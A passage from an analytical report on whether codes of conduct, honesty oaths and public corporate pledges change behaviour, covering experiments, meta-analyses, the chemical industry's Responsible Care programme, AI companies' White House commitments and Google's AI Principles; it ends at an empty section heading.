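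A code's tone may also affect what workers think of their employer. Kouchaki, Gino and Feldman (2019), in *The Ethical Perils of Personal, Communal Relations*, compared codes that say "we" with codes that say "employees" or "members". They found that the warmer wording made people less loyal and less honest, the opposite of what they had expected. Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Company's Code of Conduct Encouraging … Misconduct?* (2020) describes an experiment with 151 freelancers hired for data entry, who could earn an extra $2 by overstating how much they had typed. In the first week, 40 per cent of those who had read the "we" code overstated their work, compared with 14 per cent of those who had read the formal code and 25 per cent of those who had read no code.

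With about 50 people in each group, the gap between 40 and 14 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. But neither figure differs reliably from the 25 per cent in the group with no code. The experiment therefore suggests that wording matters, but it does not show that a formal code is better than none.

Two further experiments had similar results. In one, readers of the "we" code falsely claimed to have solved 2.83 of five impossible puzzles on average, against 2.06 for readers of the formal code. In the other, with 134 students, the "we" group cheated nearly three times as much. Kouchaki and her colleagues think people took the warm wording as a sign that the organisation would forgive them, since readers of the "we" code expected milder punishment. They also found more reported misconduct at large manufacturers with "we" codes, though companies that choose warm language may differ in many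 other ways.

In June 2023 Harvard University placed Gino, who co-wrote the "we" paper, on leave and asked journals to retract four of her articles over concerns about data tampering, according to Many Co-Authors, a website her collaborators set up to record who collected the data for each of her papers. She denies wrongdoing and sued the university. Kouchaki and Feldman told the project that Gino had collected the data for none of the five studies in the "we" paper, whereas her co-authors on the retracted signing paper said she had collected the data for two of its three studies. Nobody has vetted these answers. The journal's page for the "we" paper carries no correction or expression of concern. An independent replication would still be a sensible precaution before a company rewrites its code of conduct based on this result.

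### Evidence for the newspaper test

The evidence on the newspaper test and the reversibility test is indirect, because none of the experiments above had people imagine a front page or trade places with the people they affect. The closest evidence comes from the few oaths, out of 21, that appealed to other people's opinion or to conscience, and their results were mixed. The oath stating that most people think honest reporting is right raised compliance significantly, by almost 5 points, but it told participants what others think, whereas people taking the newspaper test have to imagine it. The oath about earning the trust of fellow citizens raised compliance by only about half a point. An oath about showing empathy and another about avoiding guilt raised it somewhat more, but neither differed significantly from no oath.

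Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to trust and self-image may have done little because the game was anonymous and participants had nobody to impress. They suggest such appeals might work better for public decisions. If that is right, the newspaper question will be most useful where exposure is a real possibility. Buffett's managers work for a company that reporters follow closely, and the weather app's engineers know that an outsider can inspect its network traffic. A team that builds an internal tool for sorting job applications has less reason to worry about appearing in a newspaper, even if the tool does a lot of harm.

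The honesty games may also understate the effect of these questions. Everyone in the tax game knew the honest answer, so the oath experiments didn't test whether a question can help people notice a problem they have overlooked, which is the purpose of the newspaper test. On the other hand, the newspaper test leaves people to supply their own rule, whereas the more effective oaths gave them a specific one. For example, a product manager who wants the app to log exact positions can pass the test by imagining a favourable article about personalised forecasts.

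A direct test would not be expensive. A company could ask the newspaper question at the end of a random half of its design reviews and compare how many designs teams then change in each half. It could also tell some teams that an outside reviewer will read the minutes, to find out whether a real audience has more effect than an imagined one.

### From a one-minute game to a product

Promises seem to fade quickly. In the megastudy, some people took their oath before the sorting task, which lasted two minutes at most, and others took it afterwards, immediately before they reported their income. Compliance was 82.3 per cent without an oath, 85.0 per cent when the oath came before the task and 87.4 per cent when it came after. The gain was about half as large when the oath came before the task. Zickfeld and colleagues regard the 2.4-point difference as too small to matter because it falls below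 the five-point threshold they had set, but it is large compared with the gain from taking an oath.

Measurements at two points in time are too few to show how much of an oath's effect would remain after six months. The freelancers who read the "we" code were still cheating more in their second week, so some effects of a text may last longer. But these results give little reason to expect that a pledge signed in January will influence a design review in June.

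The effect of an oath also depends on the kind of lie. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers who could sign a truth-telling oath sent fewer dishonest messages in a game, 41 per cent against 56 per cent, though the overall difference was borderline significant. The oath cut selfish lies by more than half but had much less effect on lies that benefited both the liar and the listener. Compromises on a product often look like the second kind to the team, because shipping on Friday suits the engineer, her manager and the advertiser, and the users who lose by it have no part in the decision.

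An oath's effect on a team could depend on how many truthful reports the team needs. Suppose five engineers each have to report whether their part of the weather app stores exact positions, and are as honest as the players in the tax game. Each has a 68.7 per cent chance of reporting truthfully without an oath and an 81.5 per cent chance with the best oath. If the team needs all five truthful reports to find every problem, the oath raises its chance of doing so from 15 to 36 per cent. If one truthful report is enough to expose the log, the chance is already above 99 per cent without the oath, so the oath hardly matters. These figures assume that the engineers decide independently, but colleagues who share an office and a manager rarely do.

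The oath experiments apply most directly when one person states a fact that others can't easily check, such as that she ran the privacy test or deleted the old log. The evidence favours a pledge that names the exact act, such as "I have checked that this release sends no exact coordinates", and that the engineer types out just before the release. Such a pledge is more or less a checklist item, and it might well stop her from claiming a check she never made. But if her manager has already sold the location data to an advertiser, she can report the log honestly and the app will still ship with it.

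## Codes inside organisations: existence against enforcement

An employee who reads a code in an experiment has only the text to go on, but at work she also knows whether her manager follows it and what happened to the last person who broke it. Researchers have tried to separate these influences by comparing organisations with and without a code, and organisations that enforce their code with those that don't. Enforcing a code predicts how people behave better than having one, which predicts very little. However, much of the evidence on enforcement comes from employees who rated both their managers and the misconduct around them, so it doesn't establish that enforcement caused the difference in behaviour.

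### Why 79 findings disagree

Of the 79 studies of business codes that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, 35 per cent found that codes were effective, 16 per cent found a weak link with better conduct, 33 per cent found no significant link, and 14 per cent had mixed results. In the remaining study, published by the Ethics Resource Center in 1994, employees took a poorer view of conduct at work if their company had a code but did nothing else to support it. The effect was positive if the company had also set up ethics training and an ethics office.

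The percentages are only a rough guide. The smallest survey had 17 questionnaires and the largest 10,000, but the tally gives them equal weight. A 1987 study by Mathews counts three times, as a weak link, as no link and as a mixed result. Kaptein and Schwartz list one survey of accountants among the favourable results, although they write elsewhere in the review that these accountants had noticed no improvement in behaviour.

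The third of studies that found no effect are not strong evidence against codes, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, as the ACM experiment could have. Chance can't explain the 28 favourable results among the 79 studies. If codes did nothing and each study ran one sound test, only about one study in 40, or two of the 79, would find a significant benefit. Either some codes help, or many of the studies were biased towards a favourable result.

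Some studies of company codes probably did lean towards favourable results. Most relied on people's perceptions, and Kaptein and Schwartz found that questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods, especially when people rated their own company's code. In a 1980 survey, 91 per cent of managers were satisfied with their company's code, but a manager can be satisfied without knowing whether the code has ever prevented a bribe.

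Researchers also defined codes and their success differently. Some studied lists of values and others studied specific rules. Some looked for less fraud or child labour, others for a better corporate reputation. Even within a single survey, the result can depend on what is measured. Pierce and Henry, whose study is summarised in Schell-Busey's *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), asked 356 information technology professionals about nine ethical situations. Respondents with a company code differed from those without one in six situations when judging what their company would approve of, but in only one when giving their own judgement. Kaptein and Schwartz count the study as favourable, but it suggests that employees can learn from a code what their company officially disapproves of without coming to disapprove of it themselves.

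Only four of the 79 studies used anything like objective records of conduct. Mathews compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980, and found a slight effect that was not significant. Kaptein and a colleague found a more favourable result at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, using an internal register of damage to company property. Six months after the airport introduced a new code, damage to its vehicles had fallen by 25 per cent. The study had no comparison airport, so other changes at Schiphol in those months could have contributed to the fall. Kaptein was also a director at the consultancy KPMG Integrity, where he had helped more than 40 companies develop their codes.

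Other studies of official records are no more consistent. Schell-Busey describes one by McKendall and colleagues that found no relation between codes and safety violations at 108 manufacturers. Schnatterly matched 57 companies convicted of economic crimes with 57 that had no convictions. Companies with codes were no less likely to have committed a crime, but they had committed fewer crimes.

### Existence and enforcement in the meta-analyses

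A meta-analysis improves on a tally by estimating the size of an effect. Researchers convert each study's result to a common scale, often a correlation, and average them, giving larger studies more weight. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), the best-known meta-analysis on misconduct at work, pooled more than 30 years of research. The apples are individuals, the cases are the moral issues they face, and the barrels are their organisations. Codes are part of the barrel, and the meta-analysis treats a code's existence and its enforcement as separate factors.

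*Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), a review for the British professional body for human resources, found across 136 studies that the existence of a code did very little to discourage unethical behaviour, while enforcement had a moderate effect. By the usual convention, a moderate correlation is about 0.3. If the effect here is roughly that size, differences in enforcement would account for about 9 per cent of the variation in conduct (0.3²). That would leave most of the variation unexplained, but it is a lot for a single management practice.

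Separating existence from enforcement also explains some of the disagreement among earlier studies. Studies that only compare companies with and without a code group companies that dismiss people for breaking it with companies where nobody has opened it since it was written. Their results depend on how many of each kind are in the sample.

Kish-Gephart and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that several factors predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted people's stated intentions. They suggest that unethical choices may often be impulsive, and that researchers have focused too much on deliberate calculation. If so, vignettes may sometimes understate an organisation's influence, because they give people time to think and nobody nearby to copy. A code may also have little effect on impulsive choices, because it is written for people who stop to consult it.

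Barends and colleagues gave the finding on enforcement an A for trustworthiness, a grade their scale assigns to randomised trials. This makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, since companies normally decide for themselves whether to enforce their codes. They also gave an A to the claim that moral reminders prevent unethical behaviour, although the most famous experiment on such reminders had failed to replicate in 25 laboratories the year before.

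Schell-Busey's own meta-analysis, a doctoral dissertation in criminology, is more favourable to codes. She found that codes had a significant positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management.

The results may differ partly because the analyses counted different outcomes. Schell-Busey included judgements about whether an act is wrong, whereas Kish-Gephart and colleagues included only what people intended to do or did. A code states what is wrong, so it can affect such a judgement more easily than it can affect an act. Schell-Busey also separated answers about a whole company from answers about the individual, because a correlation across companies measures something different from a correlation across people. Pierce and Henry's survey, for example, supports codes at the company level but hardly at all at the individual level.

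The two analyses may also disagree less than they seem to, because pooling data from thousands of people can make even a tiny effect statistically significant. Codes may have a real effect that is too small to be of much use on its own.

### What managers do with the code

Neither meta-analysis shows much about what enforcement involves day to day. In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) looked at whether a company had a code, what the code contained, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how senior and local managers treated it. Together, these factors explained 32 per cent of the misconduct that employees had observed, while the code alone explained very little.

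The detailed results are in an earlier version, *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009), whose figures differ slightly. A survey company sent questionnaires to 3,075 Americans chosen to represent organisations with more than 200 employees, and 2,390 replied. They reported how often in the past year they had seen or known first-hand of misconduct such as misleading customers, offering improper gifts or trading on inside information. The average was 1.40 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), so most people had seen little. About 71 per cent said their organisation had a code.

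Kaptein then added the factors one at a time and measured how much of the variation in people's answers the model could account for:

| Factors in the model | Variation in observed misconduct explained |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, location and position of the respondent | 0.5% |
| + the organisation has a code | 2.4% |
| + how often the company communicates it | 5.1% |
| + how clear, accessible and useful that communication is | 16.0% |
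| + how many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| + how senior and local managers treat it | 30.9% |
| + combinations of these factors | 32.5% |

The amount each factor adds depends partly on the order in which Kaptein entered them. The number of issues covered adds less than 2 points in this table, but it would have added more than 10 if entered straight after the existence of the code. Codes that cover many issues also tend to be well communicated, and any effect the two factors share is counted under whichever is entered first. The table therefore can't show that content hardly matters. The simple correlations don't depend on order, and they give the same result on the main comparison. The correlation with observed misconduct was −0.15 for having a code and −0.52 for the behaviour of local managers.

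Kaptein also separately analysed employees whose ratings of both senior and local managers were in the lowest quarter. Among them, neither the code's content nor its communication was significantly related to misconduct. Local managers seem to matter more than senior ones, because employees saw relatively little misconduct when their own managers took the code seriously, even if senior management hardly did.

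In the model with all the factors, having a code and communicating about it often were both associated with slightly more misconduct. Kaptein suggests that companies may adopt codes because they already have a problem, and that employees who know the rules may notice more violations. Both explanations are plausible, but the result for having a code is hard to interpret. Kaptein writes that he excluded people without a code when he analysed the other factors, since they can't rate how managers treat one. If he had excluded them all, he could not have estimated the effect of having a code, because everyone left would have had one. The model also includes about 2,200 people, although only about 1,700 had said they had a code. This one coefficient is too uncertain to support a claim that codes do harm.

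### Does enforcement cause better conduct?

The strong result for managers is less informative than it looks because of how Kaptein measured it. Respondents rated whether their managers set reasonable goals, were good role models, knew what was going on, were approachable, would never authorise misconduct and would respond properly to it. Only the last of these describes enforcement, and a company with no code could have managers like that. Part of the correlation is also true by definition. Respondents counted misconduct by "employees or managers", so a manager who told staff to mislead customers would lower the rating and raise the count.

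The same person also rated the managers and reported the misconduct. Someone who resents their employer may rate the managers more harshly and remember more misconduct than a contented colleague would. Suppose that general feelings about the employer account for a quarter of the variation in each answer. The two answers would then have a correlation of about −0.25 even if managers had no influence on conduct. That is nearly half the correlation Kaptein found for local managers. The real share could be smaller or larger. Kaptein thought that using people with experience of filling in questionnaires might have reduced the problem, and he warned against drawing causal conclusions from the survey.

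Companies that enforce their codes also differ in other ways. A company that investigates complaints and dismisses offenders probably has better accounting controls and more selective recruiters, and may be under less pressure to hit its targets. Any of these could reduce misconduct without the code. Causation can also run the other way, because unpunished misconduct will convince employees that their managers don't care. Kaptein and Schwartz recommended measuring several companies before and after they introduce a code, which would address some of these problems, but they knew of only three studies that had followed organisations over time.

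Some experiments avoid the problem by varying enforcement directly, though mostly in hypothetical situations. In an exercise by Laczniak and Inderrieden, business students worked through a manager's in-tray containing some ethical problems. A code made a difference only if it stated penalties, and then only for illegal acts, not merely immoral ones. This limit matters because much of what worries people about software is legal. Schell-Busey describes two more experiments. Accountants in Shapeero's scenarios were less likely to under-report their chargeable hours if the company had a code, and less likely still if the company threatened to dismiss people for under-reporting. In Kronzon's vignettes, punishing an illegal act changed students' opinion of whether the company regarded it as legitimate, but having a code did not.

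These experiments make it more likely that enforcement has some effect of its own. They suggest that a penalty gives people more to lose by breaking the code and also shows that the company meant what it wrote. However, Paolillo and Vitell, also in Schell-Busey's review, found that neither a code nor its enforcement affected business managers' intentions to bribe an official or to change an offensive advertisement.

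Enforcement can also fail because of how a company carries it out. Barends and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which penalties worked less well when leaders justified them as a deterrent, apparently because people felt distrusted. In another experiment, people treated misconduct by top performers more leniently than misconduct by weak ones. A company that enforces its code this way will teach employees that the rules do not apply to anyone valuable enough. Companies also have to detect misconduct before they can punish it, and closer monitoring had a large effect on misconduct in a meta-analysis of experiments.

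### When colleagues ignore the rules

Employees also learn the rules by watching each other, and what they see may contradict the code. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, tested such conflicts with a story about Alex, a new manager at a technology company who has to choose between three shortlisted suppliers. One of them sends Alex an expensive smartphone. In 90 days at the company, Alex has seen what the other managers do with their gifts.

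The researchers varied three things. The code either required employees to return all gifts or did not mention gifts. The company threatened violators with either dismissal and possible prosecution or a verbal warning and some training. Alex's colleagues either accepted every gift or sent every gift back. Participants estimated how likely Alex would be to keep the phone, and how likely they would be to keep it themselves.

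In the first study, 275 people recruited online also explained their answers. When the rule was clear but colleagues took gifts anyway, participants cited the colleagues' behaviour 59 times as a reason for Alex to keep the phone, but only 20 times as a reason to keep it themselves. They gave moral reasons for refusing 32 times for themselves and 7 times for Alex. People probably underestimate how much they follow others, as Koetz and Hudson argue, although some participants may have wanted to look good. Either way, a company will get a more favourable answer if it asks staff whether they would follow the code than if it asks what their colleagues would do.

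In the second study, an experiment with 374 people, colleagues' behaviour had the strongest effect on whether participants intended to keep the gift. When colleagues behaved badly, a clear rule combined with a severe penalty reduced that intention, but a clear rule without the penalty did not. A severe penalty without a clear rule could backfire.

The participants never saw any enforcement, so this is not direct support for it. They read that the company would punish violators, and in half of the stories they also read that everybody took gifts, apparently without consequences. Many participants treated the threat as just more text. One wrote that Alex would conclude that the code was "purely for show". Koetz and Hudson suggest that a severe penalty can backfire because a threat that nobody carries out is further proof that the company does not mean what it writes.

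It is more surprising that the threat worked at all when it came with a clear rule. Several participants pointed out that Alex was new and could not count on the leniency that established managers enjoyed, which may explain the result. If so, the effect may wear off as an employee settles in and sees more people break the rule without being punished, though a one-off vignette can't test this.

The importance of colleagues fits with the bribery game at the technology company, where employees who thought bribery was normal were more likely to bribe. Barends and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 33 controlled studies of social influence as evidence that misconduct is contagious. They warn that a company can accidentally spread misconduct by talking too much about how common violations are, because employees may conclude that everyone does it.

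A manager can also overrule a code, even when the code protects employees who report the truth. Kaptein and Schwartz describe a 1982 experiment by Ford and colleagues that used a scenario in which a boss's large mistake in a report makes a break-even project look very profitable. The boss asks an employee to sign the false report and destroy the real figures. Some participants read that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, while others read that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3 per cent. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not really effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence than the code.

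Most of this research concerns bribes, gifts, fraud and expense claims, and little concerns what a company makes. The few studies that come closer to products disagree. According to Schell-Busey, Boo and Koh asked people how likely their organisation was to pay bribes, exceed pollution limits or ignore unfavourable reports on a product. People whose organisation had a code gave more ethical answers, and enforcement added to the effect. Stohs and Brannick surveyed 348 Irish managers and found that codes were related to their judgements of unfair pricing and late payment, but not of pollution or the sale of unsafe products.

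A rule against gifts is also easier to enforce than most rules about design, because anyone who checks can tell whether Alex kept the phone. A manager who wanted to discipline the weather app's engineers for collecting more data than necessary would first have to define "necessary". If the location log had passed a design review, the manager would also have to explain why the reviewers, who may include the manager, had approved it.

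## Value statements and public pledges

When a company enforces its own code, its managers can quietly decide not to discipline their own people. If the promise is public, outsiders can help enforce it and compare it with records the company does not control, such as pollution data, lawsuits and government contracts. Researchers who have made this comparison have mostly found that companies with a public promise behave no better than companies without one. Among AI companies, Anthropic has kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance despite considerable losses. Google deleted its best-known pledge fourteen months before signing a contract that the pledge would have made hard to defend.

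### How a promise could bind the company that makes it

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) explains why a company might gain from declaring a value. At a firm known for excellent customer care, an employee can save effort on any given day by giving slightly worse care. Nobody could prove the difference in court, so a contract can't solve the problem. Colleagues can still see the shirking and, if they agree on the standard, shun the person responsible. By declaring customer care a value, the firm helps create that agreement, tells employees not to sacrifice care for profit, and attracts applicants who already share the value.

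The weather company could try this by announcing that it collects only the data a forecast needs. The engineer who objects to the location log could then cite that promise, and her manager would have to explain why the company was breaking it. But Guiso and colleagues add that senior people must follow the norm themselves, or nobody else will enforce it.

Outside the company, customers can respond to a broken promise by deleting the app and investors by selling their shares. A court may be able to act if the promise is definite enough for a judge to recognise a breach. All of them first have to find out about the breach. A promise never to send exact coordinates is definite, and outsiders can check it in the app's network traffic. "Do the simple thing that works", one of Anthropic's seven values, is probably too vague to support a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises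 vague, and they can usually rewrite any that prove too specific.

### Advertised values and what employees see

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) conclude in *The value of corporate culture* that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant" to a firm's performance. They read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 in 2011 and found that 85 per cent listed values and about 70 per cent listed integrity or a related word such as honesty or accountability.

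*The Value of Corporate Values*, an early draft by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), tests more directly whether the websites were accurate. The researchers matched 197 of the companies with employee surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks employers. Employees of companies that advertised integrity did not rate their employers higher for integrity than employees elsewhere rated theirs, and the same was true of the other advertised values. Managers' ratings were also unrelated to the websites, so the explanation is not simply that managers believed in the values but failed to pass them on.

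This test could have missed a weak relationship. A sample of 197 companies gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.20 (2.8/√197), which would account for 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. The companies had also applied to be ranked as good employers, so the worst ones were probably missing. Employees barely distinguished between the values, and their ratings for each one correlated at 0.83 to 0.96 with their general opinion of the company as a place to work. The test therefore shows little more than that employees do not think better of companies that advertise integrity.

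Lawsuits offer a measure of company conduct that doesn't depend on employees' moods. Guiso and colleagues found no detectable relationship between whether a company advertised integrity as a value and how many securities-fraud class actions it had faced. Customers, however, were more satisfied with companies that advertised it. The researchers suggest that companies may write their values mainly for customers, and satisfied customers may know little about how a company treats anyone else.

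Employees' opinions of their managers predicted more about a company than the values on its website did. For the 2013 version, the researchers used surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies, who rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words". Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on that statement had a market value, relative to their assets, that was 0.19 standard deviations higher. With a different adjustment for employees' general feelings about the company, the figure was 0.47, so the size of the relationship is very uncertain. The relationship may also not be causal, since a profitable company can more easily keep its word. Guiso and colleagues write that only a field experiment could convincingly settle whether it is.

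Financial performance is also a poor test of a promise to the public, because keeping the promise may cost money. The weather company would lose its advertiser's payments if it stopped recording exact positions, but its users might be better off. Studies of the chemical industry come closer to measuring the harm that a promise is supposed to prevent.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

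By the end of the 1980s, the American chemical industry had a bad reputation, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's carelessness also hurt its more careful competitors.

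In October 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to verify. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

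The codes also required activities rather than results. Companies had to keep reducing their waste and releases, but they decided how much and by what method. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

There was reason to think the programme might work anyway, since a chief executive whose company lagged behind might be embarrassed at a meeting of competitors, and companies could learn from each other how to pollute less. But a careless company could also join for the reputation and change nothing. King and Lenox warn that the shared code could act as a smoke screen. Outsiders can see which companies are trying when each responds to public anger in its own way, but not when every company signs the same document.

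Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that he and King had studied 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for differences in plant size and products. They found that members of the Responsible Care programme had reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. A member could therefore have published an honest report of falling emissions that didn't show readers that companies outside the programme were doing better.

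Companies chose whether to join the association, and those with the hardest pollution problems may have had the most to gain from membership, so members' slower progress does not prove that the programme was useless. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used statistical methods to try to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 per cent, with more toxic chemicals weighted more heavily. These methods rest on assumptions that cannot be fully tested, but the estimate does not support the idea that hidden differences between companies masked a benefit.

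In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that Responsible Care reduced serious accidents at work, meaning those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. This result is more favourable than the one on pollution, and the difference makes sense because accidents cost the industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A company that prevents an explosion saves its own plant, whereas most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to other people. King and Lenox had expected companies to learn from a shared code when the advice was also in their own interest.

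### What outside auditors added

From 2005, members of Responsible Care had to get certified by an outside body, which should have exposed companies that had adopted the codes only on paper. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

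*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Severe accidents are rare, so that study could more easily have missed a modest improvement.

One likely reason is that an auditor can certify only what the code requires. If the code requires a waste reduction programme, the auditor will check for the programme, and a plant can pass without releasing less waste. Better enforcement can't fix this unless the code also requires the reduction itself.

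Many multinational companies publish codes of conduct for their supplier factories and send auditors to check working conditions. Vandenbroucke (2023), in *The portrayal of effectiveness of supplier codes of conduct*, reviewed 33 studies of such codes and found that their effects were uneven and that they often failed to improve conditions. She suggests that some factories work on their audit scores at the expense of the conditions the scores are meant to reflect.

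The better results in her review came with sustained pressure. A researcher who interviewed workers at nine Chinese toy factories in 2004 found that codes from the factories' Swedish customers had achieved little or nothing. Conditions had improved by 2009, and the researcher linked this partly to the number of audits and to trust between the factories and their customers. A study of 484 audits at Hewlett-Packard production sites in 14 countries found that local regulators and a free press also mattered. A public code may therefore have more effect where someone other than its author already monitors the work it covers.

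### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on the models' limits and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance.

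Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed less than six months earlier, had the lowest, at 13 per cent. Scores varied just as widely between promises:

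| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
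| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which companies also do to advertise them. The promise to empower safety teams comes closest to giving someone the authority to change a release, but only Google and Inflection published adequate evidence of keeping it. They received credit partly for building safety assessments into the process before a launch.

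The scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish their evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some of it private. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, but describing those defences in detail would help thieves. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 per cent, but the scores they report for individual companies fit the lower figure.) On the other hand, the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

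Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them. They attribute much of the disagreement to unclear wording in the commitments, such as "advancing privacy". In the July version, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any that companies had already released. A signatory could therefore have released a weaker model without testing it and not broken its commitments.

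There is also no comparison with what the companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored 74 per cent on average, against 41 per cent for the other ten. These six include the largest AI developers, which may have been testing their models and publishing reports before the White House asked them to. To show that the commitments changed what companies did, a researcher would need scores from before July 2023, or a documented case of a release that changed because of them.

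Companies' own safety policies might provide cases in which a framework changed a release. Google's Frontier Safety Framework is a set of procedures for risks from its most capable models. In *Responsible AI*, a blog post from February 2025, Google writes that it applied the framework when it evaluated Gemini 2.0, but the post does not name a release that the framework delayed, restricted or altered. The list of applications that Google once promised not to build is a better source for decisions that outsiders can see.

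### Google's AI Principles

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google's management resisted, then decided not to renew the contract. The company published its AI Principles on 7 June. Employees had forced the decision without any such text to appeal to, so the principles did not cause it.

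Google described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Most of the text consists of seven general aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. But it ends with four applications that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
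- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help someone do so directly
- surveillance that breaks international norms
- anything designed for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or the generally accepted principles of international law

The list was clearer than most value statements, but it still allowed many kinds of military work. Google said in the same document that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The weapons clause also depended on a technology's principal purpose, which would have ruled out a missile guidance system. A program that labels vehicles in drone footage is harder to classify, since an analyst could use its output to choose a target or to avoid hitting a school bus.

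The principles appear to have influenced at least one decision. Later in 2018, Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract that could have lasted ten years. A spokesperson said that the company "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", according to the Fox Business article *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. The spokesperson also said that Google lacked the government certifications for parts of the work, so it may have given up little by declining on principle.

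In December 2022, with its principles unchanged, Google accepted a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. This did not necessarily break the pledge, because cloud computing is not a weapon. But it weakens the JEDI decision as evidence that the principles constrained Google, since the company agreed to sell the same customer a similar service four years later.

If a pledge leads one company to drop a project, another company may still build it. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the data company Palantir took over Google's work on Maven. The military still got its software, though Google's employees had kept the company out of the programme, which may have been what they mainly wanted.

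### How Google removed the list

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no list of forbidden applications. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the whole passage was gone from the company's website. Google instead promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 text had applied that balancing test to technologies that might cause overall harm, but not to weapons.

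Google gave its reasons in the *Responsible AI* post. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and international bodies had published common standards, so companies no longer had to invent their own. Google also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should win it and that companies should help support national security.

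The last argument is serious, since someone who believes a democracy needs the best available technology to defend itself can reasonably see a ban on weapons work as a mistake. But Google did not make that case openly. The post never mentions weapons or surveillance, and its title refers to an annual report. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) described the change as Google backtracking on its own principles.

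In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice, after advancing in it. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg and described by The Next Web show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the real reason, Google was still refusing some weapons projects a year after deleting its public promise to do so. People with the authority to review a project may have mattered more than the published text, although the reviewers could have learned their standards from the old principles.

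### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

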